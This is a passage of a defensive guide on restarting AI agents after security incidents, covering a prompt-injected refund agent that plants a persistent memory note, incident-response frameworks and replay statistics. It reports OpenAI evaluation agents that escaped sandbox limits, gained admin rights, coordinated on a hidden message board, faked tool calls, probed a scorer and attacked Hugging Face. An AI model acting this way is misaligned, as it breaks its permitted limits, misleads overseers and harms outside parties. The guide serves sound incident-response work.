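# Restarting an AI agent safely after a security incident

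## What is contained, and what a restart involves

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. A tool is any function the model can trigger, such as looking up a database record, sending an email or making a payment. Because an agent holds credentials and acts without waiting for a person, an attack or a mistake can lose money or leak data within minutes. The usual first response is containment, which means stopping the agent from acting by cutting off its tools, credentials or network access, or by stopping its processes. A restart restores some or all of the contained agent's ability to act. Before a restart, somebody has to work out what went wrong and which parts of the agent can still be trusted.

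In an invented example, a shop runs a support agent that reads customer mail, looks up orders, replies, issues refunds of up to $200 and keeps notes between sessions. A message arrives with instructions hidden in it, and the agent follows them. It pays 14 refunds of $190 to a single account, $2,660 in all, and stores a note that refunds to this account are pre-approved. The limit doesn't block any of the payments because each is below $200. The shop finds out and cuts the agent off.

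This attack is a prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its operator. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's email as a single stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts it should obey. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) call this instruction–data confusion in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on agents. In 52 of the 57 prompt-injection attacks they catalogued, the attack took effect when the agent processed the attacker's text. The refunds fit that pattern. The note takes effect later, and it is what makes the restart difficult.

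### The parts that can carry an incident forward

| Part | What it is | In the refund agent | After switching off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces text and tool calls | Took the email's instructions for the shop's | Unchanged |
| Harness | The software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces its limits | Feeds in the mail, refuses refunds above $200 | Same code and settings load again |
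| Context window | The text the model reads at each step: instructions, messages, tool results, its own earlier output | The hidden instructions and the 14 refunds | Empty, unless the harness saves and reloads sessions |
| Persistent memory | Notes, summaries, files or indexes that outlast a session and feed into later ones | The "pre-approved" note | Unchanged |
| Tools | The functions the model can call, and the services behind them | Mail, orders, refunds, notes | Unchanged |
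| Credentials | The keys and tokens that open those services | The key to the payment service | Valid until they expire or someone revokes them |

Switching the refund agent off and on again empties the context window and does very little else. Suppose the shop does exactly that. The agent comes back with no trace of the hidden instructions in its input, and for a while it behaves well. Then a request arrives from the same account. The harness loads the notes, the model reads that refunds to this account are pre-approved, and it pays a fifteenth time. No attack takes place on that day. Anyone who searched that day's mail for hidden instructions would find none. (The original message may also still be sitting in the inbox, in which case an agent that works through old mail could meet it a second time.)

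Truong-Le and colleagues found that this delay is typical of attacks on memory. Of the 34 such attacks in their collection, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves or recalls the planted text. Their inventory of state that survives a session includes memory, the document collections an agent searches, installed skills (packaged instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task), software dependencies, outside servers that supply tools, open browser sessions, and the model itself. Thirteen of the catalogued attacks plant a trigger in the model's weights, in an add-on to them, or in the template that formats its input.

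Responders to ordinary software incidents know to look for malware that reinstalls itself at boot. An agent's problem can persist as one English sentence in a notes file, correctly formatted and written by the agent with its own permissions. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that incidents such as prompt injection or tool misuse need not involve malware, a compromised credential or a network intrusion. The refund case involved none of these. The agent used its own key, on a service it had permission to use, for amounts it had permission to pay.

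### Containment, eradication and recovery

Incident responders distinguish between containment, eradication and recovery. The current American definitions come from *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which is Revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Containment prevents an incident from expanding. Eradication removes what would let it continue or return. Responders delete malware, disable breached accounts, and find and fix the weaknesses that the attacker exploited. During recovery, they restore clean backups, rebuild machines, install patches and change passwords to bring systems back to normal operation, and they confirm that the systems work.

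For the refund agent, containment means taking away the payment tool. Eradication means deleting the false note and closing the path that let a stranger's email trigger a payment. Recovery means putting the agent back on the mail queue. A shop that disables the payment key, sees the refunds stop and then issues a new key has contained the incident and begun recovery without eradicating the cause.

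The three need not run strictly in sequence. Nelson and colleagues allow recovery to begin during the response, provided the organisation applies criteria for starting it and takes into account the disruption that recovery work causes. They also accept a trade-off between speed and understanding, since a longer investigation may keep a service offline. They warn responders to look for signs of the incident on other possible targets as well as the known one, because a superficial search lets it continue elsewhere. This matters a good deal for agents, because if the shop runs a second agent that reads the same notes, containing only the first leaves the false note in use. Meghnagi and colleagues similarly recommend asking what the compromised session could have reached (documents, tools, other systems that trusted its output) as well as what the attacker did.

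The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) groups security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The Recover function covers what counts as a good recovery. Three of its outcomes apply to an AI agent almost word for word, though each is harder to achieve with an agent.

The organisation verifies the integrity of backups and other restoration assets before using them (RC.RP-03 in the framework). Nelson and colleagues describe this as checking for signs of compromise, file corruption and similar problems. A backup of the refund agent's notes made on the morning after the attack would pass a corruption check but still contain the false note. A proper check requires reading the content of the notes and knowing where each one came from.

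The organisation then verifies the restored assets and confirms normal operating status (RC.RP-05). Nelson and colleagues add that it should remedy the root causes before the system returns to production. A root cause is a condition that made the incident possible and would make it possible again if left in place. "Normal operating status" is hard to apply to the refund agent, because the agent was running normally by every technical measure on the day of the attack. Its calls succeeded and its payments stayed within the limit.

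Finally, the organisation declares the end of recovery based on criteria and completes the documentation (RC.RP-06). The framework leaves the criteria to the organisation. For a server, they might be a few clean scans and a day of ordinary traffic. An agent's output varies from run to run, so somebody has to decide how many refunds it must process without incident before recovery can be declared over. They should decide this before the restart, when it is less tempting to settle for the number already processed.

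### What guidance for AI systems adds

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, begins to adapt the framework to AI. On recovery, it notes that if an operator finds a weakness in a model, such as susceptibility to hostile input, earlier models may share it, and producing a new model that resists the attack may be difficult. Returning to the last version that worked, the usual practice in software operations, may therefore not fix the problem. The draft also recommends that operators restrict agents' network access by least privilege (granting only the permissions the present task needs, for only as long as it needs them), that they curtail, isolate or forbid the running of arbitrary code, and that they log AI traffic separately so that an investigator can tell whether a person or an AI system started an activity.

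The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the draft offers considerations and references but no specific instructions for reaching the outcomes, so it is not a procedure. It is also not final. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" for super intelligence), lists the public comment period as closed and the comments as under review, after three working sessions in April and May 2026.

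Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have issued joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies ask organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to monitor their agents continuously. They also want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment before efficiency until methods for testing agents mature, according to a passage quoted by the website TinyFish. Following this design advice also helps with a restart, because an agent is harder to bring back when its notes are undated and its payments can't be reversed.

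The closest thing to a restart procedure in official guidance comes from a small office, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, which matches containment to the type of incident. After a prompt injection, the operator blocks the malicious source so the system cannot retrieve it again, and adds stricter filtering or human approval. After tool misuse, the operator disables the tools or leaves only read-only ones enabled, and revokes the tokens. Recovery then has four steps: update the affected components, reset credentials and reduce permissions, restore a known-good state if the incident damaged data, and re-enable features gradually under stronger controls. The order is sensible, but the recovery guidance is only four lines long and does not explain how to recognise a known-good state or how gradually to re-enable features.

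Microsoft finds that most principles of incident response carry over to AI systems, including clear ownership and containing the incident first, but that a fix is harder to confirm. The same prompt may produce harmful output today and harmless output tomorrow, so a single passed test proves little, and Microsoft relies on sustained testing and a watch period after each repair. Its responders also expect several interacting causes, where older practice expected one defect. Meghnagi and colleagues add that a repair such as a rewritten system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can change behaviour in areas that look unrelated. They therefore want every recovery to include regression tests, a fixed set of hostile and ordinary cases that the operator reruns after each change.

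### Resume, roll back, rebuild, retire

"Turning the agent back on" can mean four quite different things.

Resuming means reconnecting the agent with every part unchanged since containment. This suits a false alarm or a fault entirely outside the agent, such as an outage at the payment service. Resuming the refund agent would give it back the payment tool while its notes still bias it toward the thief's account.

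Rolling back means returning some or all parts to a saved earlier version. The shop could restore the agent's notes to the version from the day before the message arrived. This would remove the false note, along with every legitimate note made since, but the agent would be as easy to mislead as before. Rolling back works when a part was sound until a known time. It doesn't fix a weakness that was there from the start, which is NIST's point about earlier models.

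Rebuilding means assembling the agent again from known-good sources, which are copies of code, configuration or data that the agent could not alter and that someone has checked. For ordinary systems, Nelson and colleagues say that replacing the hardware may be necessary when a highly sophisticated intruder's methods remain partly unknown. An operator who rents a model from a provider cannot do the equivalent for the model itself, but can switch to a different model. Rebuilding takes the most time, but it also gives the operator a chance to leave things out.

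Retiring the agent means leaving it off and giving its work to people or simpler software. This option deserves more consideration than operators tend to give it, because they see it as an admission of failure. In their joint guidance, the six agencies ask organisations to consider a full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes altogether, because the alternatives may carry less risk than an agent. For example, most refunds under $200 follow a rule that a web form could apply.

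The choice can differ from part to part. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to weigh timeliness, precision and reliability when deciding, for instance, whether to restore all files or only the affected ones. The shop might keep the model, roll back one setting in the harness, rebuild the notes from scratch and retire the agent's power to pay refunds.

### Three kinds of incident

Which of these makes sense depends on the kind of incident, and the payment record alone is not enough to identify that. Fourteen refunds of $190 to one account could have at least three causes.

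If an outsider misled the agent, as in the example, the cause is that text anyone can send is able to trigger a tool that moves money. A safe restart involves removing the planted text everywhere it was stored and restricting how outside text can trigger the tool. Until both are done, the attacker can send another message and try again.

The agent may also have exceeded its instructions with no outsider involved. Suppose one customer complained fourteen times, and the agent, which had been told to resolve complaints, found that a refund ended each conversation and ignored the shop's rule of one refund per order. The shop has nothing planted to remove, and rebuilding the agent from clean sources would reproduce the tendency, which comes from the model and from how its instructions interact with the situation. The restart needs tighter limits and closer observation, perhaps with different instructions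 or another model, and retiring the agent becomes a more serious option. In one real case, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a security evaluation.

The third possibility is a plain fault or misconfiguration. For example, the payment service responds slowly, and the harness treats the delay as a failure and resends the same refund thirteen times. The model itself worked normally. Once an engineer has corrected and tested the retry rule, the agent can more or less resume.

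Much of the guidance focuses mainly on outside attackers. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident as a compromise through AI-specific attack vectors, and Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors from their review. Nelson and colleagues define an incident more broadly, to include violations of security or acceptable-use policies whoever commits them, so their definition can cover an agent that oversteps unprompted. An incident can also be of more than one kind. In the refund case an outsider attacked, but the shop had also misconfigured its limits, setting one per payment and none per account. Until the evidence shows which kind of incident it faces, an operator does better to assume that an attacker planted the cause and that the agent has a lasting tendency to misbehave, because the restart that suits a plain fault does the most damage when the diagnosis is wrong.

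### The steps, and the research behind them

For an incident like the refund agent's, the work between containment and normal operation falls into seven steps.

1. Find the cause and test the fix. This depends on logs that the agent could not alter.
2. Start from an empty context window. This depends on having a record of unfinished work that does not come from the old one.
3. Rebuild memory and configuration from trusted sources. This depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of stored text came from and what the agent or anyone else derived from it.
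4. Issue new credentials with fewer permissions. This depends on a complete list of the keys the agent could reach, including any it picked up along the way.
5. Monitor more closely. This depends on knowing what ordinary behaviour looks like, and on someone having the time to read the alerts.
6. Return tools in stages, each a period with a fixed set of tools and limits. This depends on a test for ending each stage that the operator has written down beforehand.
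7. Require human approval for risky actions and for the restart itself. This depends on reviewers who can see enough to judge and who have the authority to refuse.

The order of the middle steps matters most, because a new payment key issued before anyone has cleaned the notes would go to an agent that still treats one account as pre-approved. Approval is listed last because it governs the return to service, but the shop would want a person to decide on refunds from the first stage.

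There is little research to support all this. Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources up to July 2026, kept 98, and extracted 452 distinct safeguards for agents. Of these, 247 aim at prevention, 141 at detection, 48 at containment, 14 at correction and 2 (0.4 per cent) at recovery.

The count of two recovery safeguards depends on how the review defines recovery. It classifies cleaning memory, rolling back dependencies and replacing an agent as correction, and reserves recovery for measures such as revocation, audit trails and notifying those affected. Much of what a restart involves would therefore fall among the 14 correction safeguards, but the two groups together still contain only 16 safeguards, about 3.5 per cent. The reviewers place scoped credentials and human approval under containment, as ways to limit the damage of an attack, and this classification doesn't cover when and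 how to lift those limits afterwards. The classification was also uncertain. Two coders working independently agreed on the type of safeguard in 69 per cent of the records they shared, with a kappa of 0.41 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). A second team might therefore count five recovery safeguards, or none, though a count of a hundred would be surprising.

The larger body of work on prevention and detection does not make up for the gap, because much of it is untested. The review records 660 cases in which a source links a specific safeguard to a specific attack. In 382 of them, nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. The reviewers rated the protection strong in 32 of the 278 cases with a test.

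## Finding the cause and testing the fix

The shop's staff will probably find the hostile email within an hour. If they only block the sender, delete the message and switch the agent back on, another thief could repeat the attack from a different address. Investigators have to distinguish the email that triggered the incident from whatever made it possible.

A symptom is the damage people notice. A trigger is the event that set off that particular failure. A root cause is a problem that would let the failure happen again if it weren't fixed. A contributing condition makes an incident more likely, makes it larger or delays its discovery, but could not have caused it alone.

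| | In the refund agent | If the shop deals with this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 14 refunds of $190 to one account | It may recover the money, but the agent is as easy to mislead as before |
| Trigger | The email with hidden instructions | Another email works just as well |
| Root cause | Text that anyone can send is able to set off the refund tool, with no check outside the model | No email can produce a refund by itself |
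| Contributing conditions | A limit per payment but none per account; no alert on repeated refunds; notes that later sessions trust | The next theft is smaller, or ends sooner |

The false note belongs in two of these rows. It was a symptom on the day of the attack, but from the next day on it is a root cause, because it can produce a fifteenth refund with no attacker present. Incidents with agents often leave something like this behind, so it may be misleading to speak of "the" root cause.

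An investigator can also go too deep and settle on a cause that the organization can't fix. The refunds did happen because the model confused instructions with data, but a shop that rents its model can't change that. The shop should look for the deepest condition it can change, which here is the open path from the inbox to the payment tool. A company that trains its own models can change more, so it should look deeper.

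### What to preserve before cleaning anything

Most of the evidence sits in the parts that the shop wants to clean. Before anyone deletes the note or resets the agent, somebody should copy:

- the full context window at each step, including anything the harness later shortened or summarised;
- every tool call with its result, along with the payment service's own record of the same calls;
- the persistent memory as it stood before, during and after the incident, with the time of each entry;
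- the permissions in force, meaning which keys the agent held, what they opened and what limits applied;
- the exact versions of the model, harness, system prompt and tool descriptions, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

The version numbers are easy to forget and can be impossible to recover. A provider may update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it, and then nobody can run the agent that failed.

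Killing the agent's processes is the quickest way to stop it, but that also empties the context window. If possible, the shop should revoke the payment key, copy the context and the notes to storage that the agent can't write to, and then stop the processes. If money is still leaving and the shop can't revoke the key, it should stop the agent first, even if that means losing evidence.

Microsoft points out that AI products often log little, keep records briefly and anonymise what users typed, for good privacy reasons. But these defaults leave an investigator unable to work out what the model read or how an attacker steered it, so operators have to settle this conflict well before an incident. The shop's logs contain customers' letters, so it might reasonably delete the logs after thirty days, but a planted note can sit unused for longer than that.

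Even plentiful records can be false or incomplete, so they need checking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs to three outside researchers, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that agents had faked tool calls in some places in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. They describe the fakes as small tests and easy to spot. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, and some seemed to break off early. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' estimate, unless the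 logs accurately recorded calls that were themselves fake.

Investigators can check the refund agent's transcript against the payment provider's ledger, since neither record depends on the other. If the transcript shows 13 refunds and the ledger shows 14, the ledger is right, and the discrepancy is also part of the incident.

Wijk and colleagues could not read all 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another described a plainly deceptive action in terms that made it look harmless. The researchers found no case of deliberate lying but doubt that they would have noticed one. An operator short of time should probably still use AI agents if the alternative is not reading the logs at all, but a person needs to check the passages that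 support the conclusion against the original record. Asking the agent under investigation why it did something calls for the same caution, because its answer is new text and may have little to do with what produced the action.

### Why randomness makes causes harder to find

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a weighted set of possibilities. Two runs from the same starting text can therefore diverge after ten words. In a chat, this changes how the answer is phrased, but in an agent, a different phrase can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result for the model to read. After forty steps, the two runs may have little in common.

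An engineer can turn off the model's randomness so that it always picks the most likely token. This makes runs more alike, though small numerical differences between machines can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. But the engineer is then testing an agent that differs from the one that failed. If the refund agent obeys the hostile email one time in ten, it may well refuse every time with the randomness off.

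How often the refund agent obeys a given email depends on probabilities inside the model, but the path from the inbox to the payment tool is a design decision that an engineer can identify and change. Microsoft's claim that the root cause of an AI failure is a probability distribution and not a line of code is therefore a fair warning about testing, but an incomplete account of causes.

Microsoft is more convincing when it says that a failure can come from a combination of training data, later fine-tuning, what the user wrote, and what the system retrieved. Each may be harmless without the others. An operator therefore needs a way to test any explanation of the cause, however plausible.

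### A test for the cause

A replay reruns the agent in isolation under the recorded conditions of the incident to see what it does. An operator can use replays to test a suspected cause against three requirements, which could be called recurrence, removal and coverage.

Recurrence means that the failure happens again in replay when the suspected condition is present. The shop builds an isolated copy of the agent with the same model version, harness, settings and notes as on the morning of the attack. It replaces the payment service with a stand-in that records requests and moves no money. It then runs the agent on the recorded mail many times. The stand-in has to give plausible answers to requests the agent didn't make that day, since no recorded answers exist for them. The shop should also write down where each replay starts, because starting just before the first bad refund, with the agent's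 earlier reasoning already in the context, will usually produce more failures than starting from an empty session.

Removal means that the failure stops when the operator takes away the suspected condition and changes nothing else. People tend to skip this requirement. A worried shop will rewrite the system prompt, switch models and lower the refund limit on the same afternoon. If the bad refunds stop, the shop won't know which change stopped them and might later reverse that one. It can keep all three changes in the live agent, but it should test them one at a time in replay.

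Coverage means that the proposed cause explains every recorded action, including those that did no damage. Suppose the hidden instructions in the email included refunds but not a note. The email would then explain the 14 payments but not the note. There may have been a second message, or the agent may tend to record whatever it has just done as standing policy, in which case it may have stored other false notes on days when nobody attacked it.

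The recurrence and removal tests can't distinguish a root cause from a trigger. If the shop deletes the hostile email from the replay, the refunds stop, so the email passes both tests even though it is only the trigger. The shop therefore needs to leave the email in, close the path from inbox to payment, and check whether the refunds stop. It should then try other emails with the same aim.

### How many clean replays are enough

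Suppose the failure occurs in one of ten replays. The shop then applies its fix, runs ten more, and sees no failure. This is almost no evidence that the fix worked, because even if it did nothing, there was a 50% chance that the only failure in twenty replays would fall in the first ten. If the agent had failed in seven of the first ten replays and none of the second ten, the result would be convincing, because with a useless fix all seven failures would fall in the first ten only about once in 650 times.

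The shop needs more replays for the rarer failure. If the true failure rate was 10 per cent and the fix changed nothing, the chance of *n* clean replays in a row is 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 29, where it is about 0.047. For a failure that occurs once in a hundred replays, meeting the same standard takes 299 clean replays.

The figure of 29 assumes that the original failure rate was 10 per cent, but one failure in ten replays is weak evidence for that. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.25 per cent to 45 per cent. If the true rate was 2 per cent and the shop happened to catch the failure early, the unfixed agent would pass 29 replays in a row more than half the time. A careful operator first replays the *unfixed* agent enough times to pin down how often it fails, even though this feels like a waste of time during an incident.

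A related calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a series of trials with no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound, which is close to 3/*n* for all but small *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3 per cent after 100 clean replays and 1 per cent after 300. To get it below one in a thousand, the shop needs about 3,000 clean replays.

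After twenty-nine clean replays, the failure rate could therefore still be about 10 per cent, which was the shop's rate before the fix. The replays are good evidence that the fix had some effect, but they do little to show that the agent is safe.

### Why neither figure holds against an attacker

Both calculations treat future cases as random draws from the same pool as the replays. That is roughly right for a fault such as a slow payment service, which occurs whether or not the harness can handle it. A thief, however, chooses the message. If 99 wordings in a hundred fail, the thief will keep trying until one works and then reuse it, so the average over all hundred understates the risk.

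After 300 clean replays, the shop can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. But if one wording in a hundred still succeeds, a thief who sends 300 different messages has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The thief also learns from each reply, while the replays reuse an email from before the fix, which a competent attacker won't send again.

A fix that doesn't depend on how the model reads a message helps here, while more replays don't solve the problem. For example, the payment service could refuse a second refund to the same account whatever the agent requests. An engineer can check that rule by reading the code and trying the edge cases, and a cleverer email doesn't affect it. Replays remain useful for measuring how often the agent *attempts* the refund, and so how much the shop is relying on the rule.

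### A restart before anyone understood the cause

In July 2026 OpenAI repaired a damaged system, resumed work within days, and then had a worse incident. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents could install software only from an internal package service called Artifactory.

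In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Such notes grew into a message board. On 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet without permission, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over it.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. Around the end of May, a team noticed an agent using the board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down.

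The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, stopped issuing the shared credential to new runs, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. For a compromised server, this was a quick and fairly thorough response.

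Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by a new route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter public account, lists the rebuild under 8 July, the same day as the renewed access, but by either account the repair lasted two days at most. On the afternoon of 8 July, agents set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the main board over the next five days, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

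OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that staff contacted Hugging Face to have some stolen credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because somebody had used them in the attack.

Willison's timeline, drawn from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, lists four repairs after the July outage: revoking credentials, deleting the messages, patching the flaw and reporting it to the vendor. All four concern the package service, not the agents, which had spent two months looking for ways around their restrictions and started again when the runs resumed.

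The flaw that responders blocked explains how agents gained administrator rights on 26 June, but it can't explain the notes of 12 May or the internet access of 26 May, because both came weeks earlier. The coverage requirement would have exposed this gap. Some staff knew about the earlier events, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered.

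OpenAI's timeline records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, all of which failed. These failures are weak evidence that the service was secure. Even if the attempts had been random trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of an attempt succeeding would be 63 per cent. They can't be treated as random trials because the agents could vary their approach, and the evaluations that began on 7 July launched at least tens of thousands of agent runs in parallel. An agent that searches for a way past a control has to be treated like an attacker who chooses the inputs, even if no outsider is involved.

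### What the cause turned out to be

OpenAI's later investigation found several conditions that the rebuild had not changed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The research model behind most of the attack had learned during training to persist, and training had sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings and for cheating. Part of that training took place while the earlier message board and internet access were available. The model already had these habits, so a clean package service could not remove them. OpenAI also lists unauthorised communication and the way agents took on goals from one another among the conditions.

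Replacing the model would not have been enough either. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator access (also described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Different models behaved similarly in similar conditions, which suggests the conditions were a large part of the cause.

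One OpenAI experiment comes close to a removal test. It measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt that customers get. This is good evidence that the missing safeguards contributed. OpenAI reports changing the harness and prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them reduced the rate. OpenAI also describes at least some of these experiments as preliminary. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, a hundredth of the original rate could still mean a number of break-ins.

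Outsiders and OpenAI differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI's report emphasizes that they were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, because most agents on the board could already derive the expected answer and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. The difference matters for the fix, since hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

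Settling such questions properly takes more access than most investigators get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation tests, which apply the removal requirement to training: researchers remove particular parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. An operator who rents a model can do none of this, and has to treat the model's tendencies as a fixed hazard and design the system's safeguards around them.

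No one could fairly be expected to have worked all this out between 5 and 7 July, since OpenAI needed weeks and a search of millions of recorded runs to do it. But the responders had traced earlier activity to ExploitGym, and the company could have kept that evaluation switched off while other work resumed. After 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym entirely and declined to clear lower-risk cyber evaluations automatically. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

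### A pause, new tests and a limited return

OpenAI had handled an earlier problem differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took actions that existing tests had not predicted. It was told to post some results only to Slack, but it also published them on GitHub because the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on required it. In this task and at least one other, it worked around security restrictions that blocked it.

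OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It reports that the retrained model stayed within bounds for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the agent's trajectory (the whole sequence of its reasoning and actions in a task) and can pause a session. It gave users a better view of what the agent was doing.

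OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards when it published the account several weeks later, on 20 July.

OpenAI notes in a footnote that the agent won't necessarily attempt the same bad action in a replay, because the model is random and nobody can reconstruct the original environment perfectly. If the bad action doesn't happen in a replay, the safeguard may have stopped it, or the agent may never have attempted it. A tester therefore has to count only the replays in which the agent attempted the action, and measure the share of those attempts that the safeguard stopped. OpenAI doesn't publish either number,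 and outsiders can't calculate any upper bound from "a small set" and "considerably more".

The severity ratings may also be misleading. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out before running. In another, the model tried to enter other employees' machines without a good reason and failed. If luck or some other barrier prevented the damage, the rating is weak evidence of what the new safeguards would do next time.

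The replays also tested whether the safeguards could catch the behaviour, but not whether OpenAI had found its cause. The company changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls, then evaluated the changes together. That may have been the right decision for returning the agent to a small group of monitored users, but without a confirmed cause, it would be weak grounds for wider access.

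Still, OpenAI handled the long-running model very differently from the July incident. It paused and tested the agent because it saw the agent's conduct as the incident. On 5 July it treated a damaged server as the incident, so it repaired the server, and the agents returned to it unexamined and in very large numbers. The two cases are not a controlled comparison, because the July evaluations deliberately ran with reduced safeguards on tasks that call for breaking into software. The only evidence for the better outcome with the long-running model is also OpenAI's own account, since Wijk and colleagues looked only at the Hugging Face attack.

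### When nobody finds the cause

Investigators sometimes never find the cause. The shop might run 300 replays without seeing a bad refund, either because the cause is gone or because the reconstruction lacks a condition that contributed to the failure. A rule against restarting without a validated cause would then keep a useful agent off indefinitely over a failure that may never recur. It would also encourage people to name a cause without good evidence so that they could get back to work.

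Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, so a response process has to be able to continue without certainty about the cause. It repairs in three stages. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next day, they look for wider patterns and extend the protection to related cases. The fix at the source, such as an adjusted model or classifier, takes longer, which Microsoft accepts because the earlier stages give responders time to work on it. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful in the first stage but hopeless as a permanent fix, because attackers adapt.

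This is sensible about delay, but it leaves open what an agent may do while the last stage remains unfinished. A workable rule is to return an ability on an unconfirmed cause only if the operator could bear the same failure happening again tomorrow. The refund agent could look up the order named in a customer's message and draft a reply for a person to send. It could propose a refund for a person to pay. It should not pay refunds itself, send mail unread or write notes that later sessions will trust. (Looking up orders is not harmless either, because a misled agent could put one customer's address into a letter to another, and so a person reads the drafts.)

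The limits should work under every explanation the shop hasn't ruled out. Suppose it can't tell whether an outsider misled the agent, the agent overstepped on its own, or the harness resent a slow payment. In all three cases, a cap of $200 per account per month would have allowed the first $190 refund and blocked the other 13, for a loss of $190 instead of $2,660. The shop should also set an end date for the provisional restart, perhaps two weeks away, after which somebody must either find a better explanation or decide again whether to continue. Without an end date, the provisional restart becomes normal operation because nobody objects.

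The July case is the best argument against even this much. OpenAI restarted with new limits, which its responders presumably expected to hold. But several of those limits were in the package service, which the agents had already got past once. While the cause is unknown, a limit is most useful in a part of the system that the incident never reached. For the refund agent, the cap belongs in the payment provider's settings, under a login the agent has never held.

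## Why the old context window should not be restored

A payment cap outside the agent limits what a second incident can cost, but somebody still has to decide what the agent will read when it starts again. Many harnesses save each session so that an interrupted agent can carry on where it stopped. The refund agent's saved session is probably intact, and reloading it is the quickest way to get the shop's mail moving. The case against reloading it rests on four premises:

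1. A model's next action depends on all the text in its context, and the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. After an incident, that text contains the harmful input, along with the reasoning and actions that the agent produced under its influence.
3. Nobody can show by inspection that a given passage is harmless.
4. A clean start usually costs less than a recurrence.

If all four hold, the agent should begin with an empty context window and a short account of its unfinished work. There is good evidence that old text influences a model's behavior. The evidence on how much inspection can achieve is more mixed, and for some agents a clean start has serious drawbacks.

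### How old text steers new actions

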